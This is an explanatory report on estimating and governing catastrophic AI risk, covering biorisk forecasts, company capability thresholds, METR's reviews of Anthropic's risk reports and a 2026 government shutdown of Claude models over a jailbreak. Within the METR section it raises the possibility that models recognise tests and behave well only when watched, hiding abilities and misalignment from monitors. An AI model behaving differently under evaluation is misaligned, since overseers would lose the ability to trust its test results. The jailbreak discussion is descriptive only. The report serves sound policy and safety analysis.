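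Carpenter and his co-authors suggest developing detailed catastrophe scenarios and having insurance specialists estimate their likelihood and cost. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (2026), Carpenter notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks.

This approach seems most useful for estimating consequences. An insurer can work out what a two-week power cut would cost whether the cause is a storm, a bomb or an AI-assisted attack. Estimating how often AI will cause such a power cut is much harder, and insurers have no claims history to use. Pricing the scenario would still reveal disagreements that can go unnoticed when people use a phrase like "significant risk".

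### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The most relevant published forecasts for biology come from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change that chance.

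The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI had several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. It fell to 0.4% if there were also mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and safeguards on AI models. The experts therefore expected the two measures together to remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI would add.

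If the yearly chance stayed constant, 0.3% would mean about a 3% chance over ten years, and 1.5% would mean about 14%. For an event that kills at least 100,000 people, a 1.5% yearly chance equals at least 1,500 expected deaths a year, compared with at least 300 at the 0.3% baseline. So an event that probably won't happen in any given decade can still justify considerable spending on prevention.

Both figures are expert judgements. A single year's outcome can't show whether a 0.3% forecast is right, because an epidemic is unlikely whether the true chance is 0.03% or 3%. The estimates are much lower than the Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, but the Delphi question covered five years and many more kinds of harm.

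#### Has the risk already reached 1.5%?

OpenAI's o3 matched the top virologists on one test in April 2025. That alone does not mean the yearly risk is now 1.5%, because that figure assumed other capabilities as well. Experts who expected the result after 2030 may also have imagined that any AI capable of it would be far more capable in other ways. The early result could mean that dangerous AI had arrived early, or that the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had thought.

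After the Forecasting Research Institute showed forecasters the results of the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, most of them slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their estimates also moved closer together after they saw the trial results and one another's forecasts. They may have converged because they had seen the same evidence or because they were reluctant to stand out, so their agreement only modestly supports the final estimates.

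The forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, an outbreak would be about twice as likely. This would follow if a quarter of the original risk came from people whom AI helps fivefold and the rest stayed the same. The total would then be 0.75 + (0.25 × 5) = 2 times the original risk. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, but they clearly expected the risk of disaster to rise by less than the uplift measured in a laboratory exercise.

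*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a 20% forecast, even if it is a good one, gives a government little help in judging whether a particular action would change the risk. The epidemic survey is more useful than most because it included questions about two specific measures, model safeguards and DNA screening. Model safeguards have limited reach because users can remove them from open-weight models. DNA screening would still apply to people who use those models, as long as they order from a supplier that screens.

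### How companies decide that a model has crossed a threshold

AI companies rarely publish a probability of catastrophe. Instead, they combine test scores, uplift trials and specialists' opinions to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. These sources often conflict, so a company's policy on doubtful cases matters as much as the threshold.

When safeguards cost much less than the harm they might prevent, it makes sense for a company to add them unless it can rule out that a model is dangerous, rather than wait for proof that it is. Let *p* be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, *H* the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it has, and *c* their cost. Adding safeguards is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *c*. With invented figures of $10 million for *c* and $1 billion for *H*, they are worthwhile if *p* is above 1%.

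#### The 2025 biology decisions

Anthropic and OpenAI both applied the more cautious policy in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter "ASL-3" protections. The relevant threshold concerned a model's ability to help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed this threshold, but it could no longer rule that out, as it had done for earlier models. It did rule it out for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day under ordinary protections.

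*AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* explains that OpenAI's framework has two levels, "High" and "Critical". In biology, High broadly means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and Critical includes helping experts develop dangerous new ones. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. It did the same for GPT-5's reasoning model in August.

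These decisions suggest that the companies' tests had become too easy to provide reassurance. They are weaker evidence that the models could help a beginner make a biological weapon, though they are sometimes cited for that. The 2025 laboratory trial, which finished after all three decisions, neither established a benefit for novices nor ruled out a large one.

#### Claude Mythos 5.2

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic judged in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold for non-novel weapons (*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). A headline saying that Mythos 5.2 "did not cross the threshold" could therefore mislead readers into thinking the model posed no serious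 biological risk.

Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability. The concern is reasonable because Mythos Preview arrived about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability. The post on capability thresholds predicted that AI would be able to support experts in developing novel biological weapons by late 2026. Anthropic's judgement suggests that this date may have been slightly too early, though "support" could mean less than the company's threshold requires.

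Companies can also change their thresholds. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic updated its thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research. Such changes can be reasonable, as early thresholds were often vague. But anyone comparing decisions from different years has to check that the threshold stayed the same, especially since the company that sets it also sells the model.

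### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Outside review can partly correct for that conflict of interest, and Anthropic tried it on a small scale in 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by the company's models, meaning actions against its intentions, to be "very low, but not fully negligible". METR published a review of the report alongside it.

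Anthropic now plans to publish a risk report every three to six months, but its policy requires outside review only "in certain circumstances". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz sees little reason not to require review every time, since the reports do not delay model releases.

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. It based this conclusion on several claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (broadly, the ability to do harm without people noticing) and very unlikely to have a severe and widespread misalignment that the company has missed. If they did have such a misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. By the company's own account, the safeguards are therefore not a very strong backup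 if those two claims are wrong.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Because their estimate relies mainly on the models' limited capabilities, it gives little reassurance about more capable successors.

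Anthropic's claims also share some of their evidence with each other. The company acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested could lead testers to underestimate both its hidden abilities and its misalignment. Multiplying the chances that each claim is wrong would then understate the chance that they are all wrong.

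METR based this review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's checks. METR had much more access to unpublished data for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which it published on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

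Those two conclusions are compatible because a threshold concerns only what a model can do, while the risk also depends on the other factors in the formula. Models are supposed to cross an early-warning threshold before the risk is high.

### The Belfer Center's nine predictions

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, works backward from an imagined disaster to its causes. Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and Antonia Juelich examine how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. They finish with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

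The Belfer predictions concern the form of the attack, so they provide no yearly probability for a risk formula. Casper, interviewed in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), defined a major event by thresholds of harm close to those in California's law. The threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries is far below the 100,000 deaths in the epidemic survey. An attack could therefore confirm the predictions without being the kind of disaster the survey asked about.

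Casper expects the kinds of harm that companies and governments already test for, mainly biological, chemical and cyber, to be a fairly good guide to how a very harmful event might happen. Casper also expects that the AI involved will probably be either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

The prediction about models would be wrong if attackers used a closed model with strong safeguards, or a specialised biological tool instead of a frontier model. But it covers most of the likely possibilities, so getting it right would not show much foresight. After a successful attack, people may also describe any failed safeguards as poor. The prediction would be a better test if "poorly safeguarded" were defined beforehand, for example by the share of harmful requests that a model refuses.

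The predictions could be hard to check even after an attack. The developer of a closed model may have records of what the attackers asked, but the developer of an open-weight model usually would not. Investigators might know how many people died and which system failed, but not which model the attackers used or how much it helped them.

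## Preparing for a jump in capability

When a model proves more dangerous than expected, its developer or a government can withhold it, let defenders use it first, limit who may use it, shut it down, or make the likely targets harder to attack. Between April and the end of June 2026, Anthropic and the US government tried all five. They improvised most of the decisions and never publicly agreed on how dangerous the models were.

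### Withholding a model and helping defenders first

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and decided, on its own, not to offer the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, selected companies and government agencies could use it to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable.

A company that withholds a model can always release it later. But withholding it reduces the company's sales, keeps the model from people who would use it well, and helps only while rivals have nothing as good. By the end of April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same simulated corporate attack as the early version of Mythos Preview.

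Early access lets defenders use the waiting time. SecureBio considers it a success in this case because defenders had time to examine exposed systems, but an ad hoc one because it depended on one company's choice. The company also decides who counts as a defender. Large software makers are an obvious choice because one fix can protect millions of users, but a small water utility isn't protected by that fix until it installs it.

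The announcement also alarmed officials in an administration that had tried to minimise regulation, and the White House then backed some safety measures, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that on 5 May the government announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

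Four weeks later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for developers of "covered frontier models", which the director of the NSA would designate based on classified cyber tests. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR Group (2026). The order rules out using the scheme to create mandatory licensing.

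Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives 1 August as the deadline for the scheme. Anthropic launched its next models on 9 June, when the government still had no agreed procedure to follow.

### The June shutdown

The two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, were closely related. Anthropic opened Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, to everyone and restricted Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners (The Tech Outlook, *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

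Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for specific exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls export controls on AI models and on access to them unprecedented. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. SecureBio cites reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, presumably because it could not separate foreign users from the rest in that time.

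#### The company's account

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

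Anthropic distinguished between narrow jailbreaks, which get some forbidden help in specific circumstances, and universal ones, which unlock a wide range of abilities. The US government, Britain's AISI and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected that someone eventually would, so it relied on several layers of protection, including monitoring and a requirement to keep customers' data for 30 days to help it investigate attacks.

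The company argued that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry, because every model has such weaknesses. It did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted the law to set out a transparent, fair and clear process based on technical facts.

#### The government's account

The government has said much less. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter. DW reports that the authorities acted after identifying potential vulnerabilities that could allow misuse. In the last full week of June, the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again.

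On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. He said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). His notice, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, refers to an evaluation of "diversion risks", the usual export-control term for goods reaching people who should not have them. According to DW, Anthropic committed, among other things, to detecting and addressing security risks proactively.

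Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic was describing a weakness in the safeguards and Commerce was warning of a risk that the wrong people would get the model. If Anthropic described the demonstration accurately, its technical argument is strong. But the company was defending its main product, and officials may have had intelligence they could not put in a letter.

| Date | Decision | Who made it | What was missing |
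|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Limit Mythos Preview to selected partners | Anthropic | A rule on who should get access |
| 9 June | Release Fable 5 to everyone | Anthropic | An agreed standard for its safeguards |
| 12 June | Require a licence for foreign access | Commerce Department | Evidence that both sides had examined, and time to contest it |
| 12 June | Switch off both models for everyone | Anthropic | A quick way to exclude only foreign nationals |
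| 30 June | Withdraw the controls | Commerce Department | A public test of whether the danger had passed |

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) compares this to a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they went along. She thinks it left them with little trust in each other.

#### Was it the right tool?

Restricting who can use a model can preserve most of its benefits if the restriction separates dangerous users from safe ones. Nationality is a poor way to separate them, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak and a foreign spy could have used an American's account. As Anthropic described it, the order covered every foreign national, so it would have excluded British staff at AISI, which had just helped test the safeguards.

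A shutdown works faster than any other measure and doesn't require judging individual users. But it is possible only for a closed model, and defenders lose access along with attackers. The case for a shutdown is strongest when no similar model is available elsewhere. Anthropic said GPT-5.5 could do what officials feared. If so, an attacker only had to switch to that model.

### Hardening the targets

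On 22 June, while both models were still restricted, the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint warning. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) tells business leaders that AI will transform cyber attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

The agencies acknowledge that the actions they recommend are ordinary. They advise organisations to disconnect systems that do not need to be online, install fixes faster, replace software that no longer gets updates, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse their response to a break-in. The agencies also urge defenders to use AI themselves.

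Hardening helps even if people disagree about how dangerous a particular model is. A hospital that can restore its records from a backup is safer against Mythos 5, an open-weight model or a human hacker. But thousands of separate organisations have to do the work, and those with the weakest defences often have the least money and staff. The statement does not oblige any of them to act, and it contains no test results or thresholds that a sceptical executive could use to judge how much the danger had grown.

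### False alarms and late action

Restricting a safe model harms its users and developer without any benefit, while waiting too long to restrict a dangerous one may let attackers do irreversible damage. The second error can be much worse, so a government has good reason to act before it has complete proof that a model is dangerous, provided it has evidence that would look different if the model were safe.

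Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that a model's safeguards are dangerously weak. If testers can find a narrow jailbreak in every model, finding one in this model leaves the chance at 5%. But if they would find a universal jailbreak in 80% of models with weak safeguards and 10% of the others, finding one would raise the chance to about 30%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the two sides in June needed to agree on whether the jailbreak was narrow or universal.

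False alarms can also do harm later, because the US system relies on companies volunteering information, and a company that expects a 90-minute ultimatum may share less of it. Anthropic had worked with the government for weeks before the launch. If another developer concludes that this cooperation did not help Anthropic, officials may learn of the next dangerous model only after its release.

The faster AI capabilities grow, the further slow procedures fall behind. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a rule that takes a year to write would apply to models with time horizons ten times as long as those it was written for. The executive order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme, about as long as Anthropic had taken to get from announcing Mythos Preview to releasing Mythos 5 (63 days).

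Reviews also reduce the time defenders have to prepare. If open-weight models will match a new closed model in four months regardless of any review, a 30-day government review before partners get access takes up a quarter of that time. The 90 days in the May draft would have taken up three-quarters. Defenders lose less time to a delay if rivals depend on copying the new model's outputs, because the delay holds rivals back too.

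Rapid progress also makes false alarms more harmful. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5.1 in September, so the 18 days of controls took up roughly a fifth of the time before a successor appeared. A short suspension that expires unless officials produce evidence would limit the harm from both false alarms and missed threats. Three days, a sixth of the length of the June controls, would be enough for the two sides to run the same test on the suspect model and its competitors.

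### Why biology would be harder

In June, an engineer could check the central claim by asking another model to find the same software flaws. There is no equally quick way to check whether a model could help someone start an epidemic. The largest laboratory trial took more than a year to set up and run, and its results were still consistent with a wide range of effects.

SecureBio expects a "Bio Mythos" moment, when a model acquires dangerous biological ability, to surprise policymakers. Mythos Preview should not have surprised them, because cybersecurity experts had long known which milestones to look for, such as writing a working exploit. Biological harm also depends on laboratory work, so the danger will probably increase gradually, with no single result that everyone accepts as the threshold. Officials may therefore disagree about what counts as dangerous, as well as whether a model has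 reached that point.

Hersman emphasises information sharing between governments and companies. Cyberattacks are common, so defenders have many cases to learn from and established ways of sharing them. Real cases of biological misuse are rare, and she finds no similar system for sharing information between government and the AI industry. The most useful information, about who is seeking biological weapons and how, is highly classified. She expects a period in which people are very worried but share few facts.

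Project Glasswing would also be difficult to copy in biology, because a vaccine maker with early access to a virology model would still not know which disease to prepare for. Evidence of dangerous biological capabilities is harder to publish too. Researchers often publish a software flaw once a fix exists, but a description of how a model helped design a pathogen could remain dangerous indefinitely.

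Biology offers extra opportunities to stop an attacker, because an attack requires physical materials. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* argues that the United States is using these opportunities poorly. Screening rules for synthetic DNA cover federally funded research but do not bind every private supplier, and health authorities often detect an outbreak only after it has begun to spread. The country also has no comprehensive federal system for stopping the deployment of a dangerous model.

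The executive order does not fill that gap, because its definition of a covered frontier model depends only on cyber ability. A model could be exceptionally dangerous in biology and still fall outside the scheme. The Belfer Center warns that excessive regulation could slow medical research. After a false alarm in biology, scientists could lose a tool they were using to develop treatments.

### Sharing information about threats

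Hersman proposes a "fusion centre" where AI companies and intelligence agencies would combine their information. A company can see what its users ask for but often does not know who they are, while an agency may know that a group wants a weapon without knowing whether AI could supply what the group lacks. Hersman cites similar recommendations from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Center for a New American Security, all US research organisations.

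Meserole agreed with the aim in his June testimony to Congress but opposed creating new channels, arguing that it is faster to build on relationships people already trust. His organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, has an information-sharing agreement between Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He asked the government to clarify what competitors may tell each other under antitrust and export-control law, and when information a company volunteers could become public.

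Meserole also denied that Mythos Preview was a surprise. In early 2025, researchers had forecast a score of about 87% on a well-known programming test by early 2026. Leading models went on to score around 80%, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos Preview. These scores support his claim that people should have expected strong models. They are weak evidence against a jump in cyber ability, because a model can't beat an 87% forecast by much on a test capped at 100%. Mythos Preview was also about seven months ahead of trend on Epoch AI's cyber index.

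Existing channels are probably the better starting point for software. The argument for a new centre is stronger in biology, where Hersman sees no established arrangement to build on. Neither option would cover every developer, since xAI is not among the forum's six members and Chinese developers of open-weight models are unlikely to join an American intelligence project.

### Testing before release

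The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, already examines models before release for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The June order adds the NSA's classified cyber tests, but Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the order gives no details of safety testing. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, although Commerce runs the existing tests.

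The NSA knows more than any civilian agency about advanced attacks, but its interest in breaking into foreign systems complicates both this role and the agency's reported request to pause cryptography research.

More testing alone would not have prevented the June dispute. The government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and still objected three days later. Test results can settle a dispute only if both sides have agreed beforehand which results would delay a release and who has the authority to delay it.

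Private testers could do some of the work. SecureBio wants independent biology tests for any model that the government buys or deploys, with legal protection for developers that submit to testing and fix the problems testers find. It also wants companies to withhold advanced biological abilities from unverified users by default. The Belfer Center proposes that the government license private auditors to enforce safeguards. Virginia is studying a voluntary version in which approved bodies would certify models. Each approach would bring in expertise that governments lack, though auditors who depend on developers for business may be reluctant to fail them.

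### Common hazard levels

Laboratories that handle microbes use four biosafety levels, each with its own rules on equipment and access, so staff do not have to negotiate precautions for each experiment. AI developers have borrowed the idea, but each company defines its own categories. Anthropic's "ASL-3" and OpenAI's "High" are worded differently, and either company can change its own.

A common scale would set the response to each level in advance. The company might have to report and repair a narrow jailbreak within a few days, while a universal one in a highly capable model might require suspension. In June, the two sides could then have argued about which kind they had found, and the answer would have determined the response.

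Such a scale needs common tests. SecureBio wants evaluators to run the same tests with the same settings so that scores are comparable across models. One reader of its proposal asked how anyone would prove that a model with a higher score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory. The difficulty of proving this is the main weakness of a common scale in biology, and uplift trials are too slow to resolve it for each release. Levels would have to rest partly on judgement and include a review date. A common scale with some arbitrary thresholds would still be better than a threshold set in 90 minutes.

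### OpenAI's plan for defenders

OpenAI published its own plan on 29 April, three weeks after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks it is wrong to restrict these models to a small group of approved partners, and wants trusted defenders to get them faster than attackers can adapt. The plan also calls for government coordination, tighter security around the most capable models and monitoring of how people use them.

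The main mechanism is OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives users who pass stricter checks more capable models with fewer restrictions. TechInformed reports that OpenAI planned to extend it to federal, state and local government and to smaller infrastructure providers. On its *Daybreak* page, which advertises its cyber defence products, OpenAI offers defenders $1 billion in credits, ten times the maximum Anthropic announced for Glasswing.

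Wider access reaches organisations that Glasswing could miss, but it also creates more chances for a dishonest employee or a stolen password to expose the model. Suppose, for illustration, that each approved organisation has a 0.5% chance of letting an attacker in. The chance of at least one failure is then 22% with 50 organisations and 92% with 500. A single stolen account is less serious than stolen weights because the company can close it. Wide access is therefore sensible only if the monitoring is good.

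OpenAI sells the product it wants defenders to adopt, but its argument is still persuasive for cyber defence, especially as OpenAI expects advanced cyber ability to spread beyond a few companies and evidence from open-weight models supports this. The argument is much weaker for biology, where approving more users would not produce anything equivalent to a software fix.

### The case for resilience

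Most of these proposals concern who gets a model and when. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that this emphasis is misplaced. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to be able to withstand misuse, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Making models behave well is only one of the defences they favour.

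They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will determine how soon society feels the effects. They think AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics both focus too much on capability. The executives expect superintelligence to overcome obstacles, and the critics see slowing its development as the main way to stay safe.

The events of June support them in one respect. Eighteen days of controls did not make hospitals or power companies harder to attack, and by the autumn an open-weight model had matched Mythos 5 on AISI's tests. Faster repairs and tested backups would still help against attacks that use that model.

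If organisations change slowly, as Kapoor and colleagues argue, they will also be slow to become resilient, and faster AI progress could leave them further behind attackers for a time. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide useful time, which is also Toner's case for temporary restrictions. But a delay achieves little if nobody uses it to strengthen defences.

The claim that resilience is the most neglected defence is more convincing in biology than in cybersecurity. The White House order on cybersecurity put hardening computer systems first. It directed officials to issue binding instructions for civilian federal systems, set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. Those private organisations can decline the help, but the order at least covers them. In biology,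 screening and outbreak detection would help against natural epidemics and attackers of every kind, but both still have large gaps.

### What is in force

NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes an accord that Trump signed in late September with Elon Musk and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, among others. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text suggests that some of these steps might later become law. Companies were already taking some of the steps, however, and critics objected to the accord's vague language and its reliance on self-policing.

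On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal...* (2026) reports that it will coordinate federal work on AI, consult companies and the public, and report to Trump and his chief of staff. The table shows the status of these measures in early December 2026.

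| Measure | Status | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force since 2 June; directs federal agencies, voluntary for developers | No |
| Commerce Department testing | Operating under voluntary agreements | No |
| Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Withdrawn on 30 June; SecureBio says Commerce can reimpose them | Yes, as in June |
| Five Eyes statement | Advice | No |
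| Company accord | Signed in September; voluntary | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Announced on 4 October to coordinate federal work | Not under its announced remit |
| California SB 53 | Binding on large developers since January | No; advisers have proposed an emergency shutdown power |

Pillsbury notes that New York has also passed laws on frontier models and that a draft federal bill would temporarily override some state AI laws. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, though Trump said soon afterwards that he did not want to cooperate too much.

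The export-control letter, which caused the confusion in June, is therefore still the federal government's only proven way to stop a release. The task force could give companies a single place to take a warning, and its leader has access to the intelligence that Hersman wants companies to have. ABC News lists members including the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the Federal Trade Commission. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. None of the officials named in those two reports runs a health agency.
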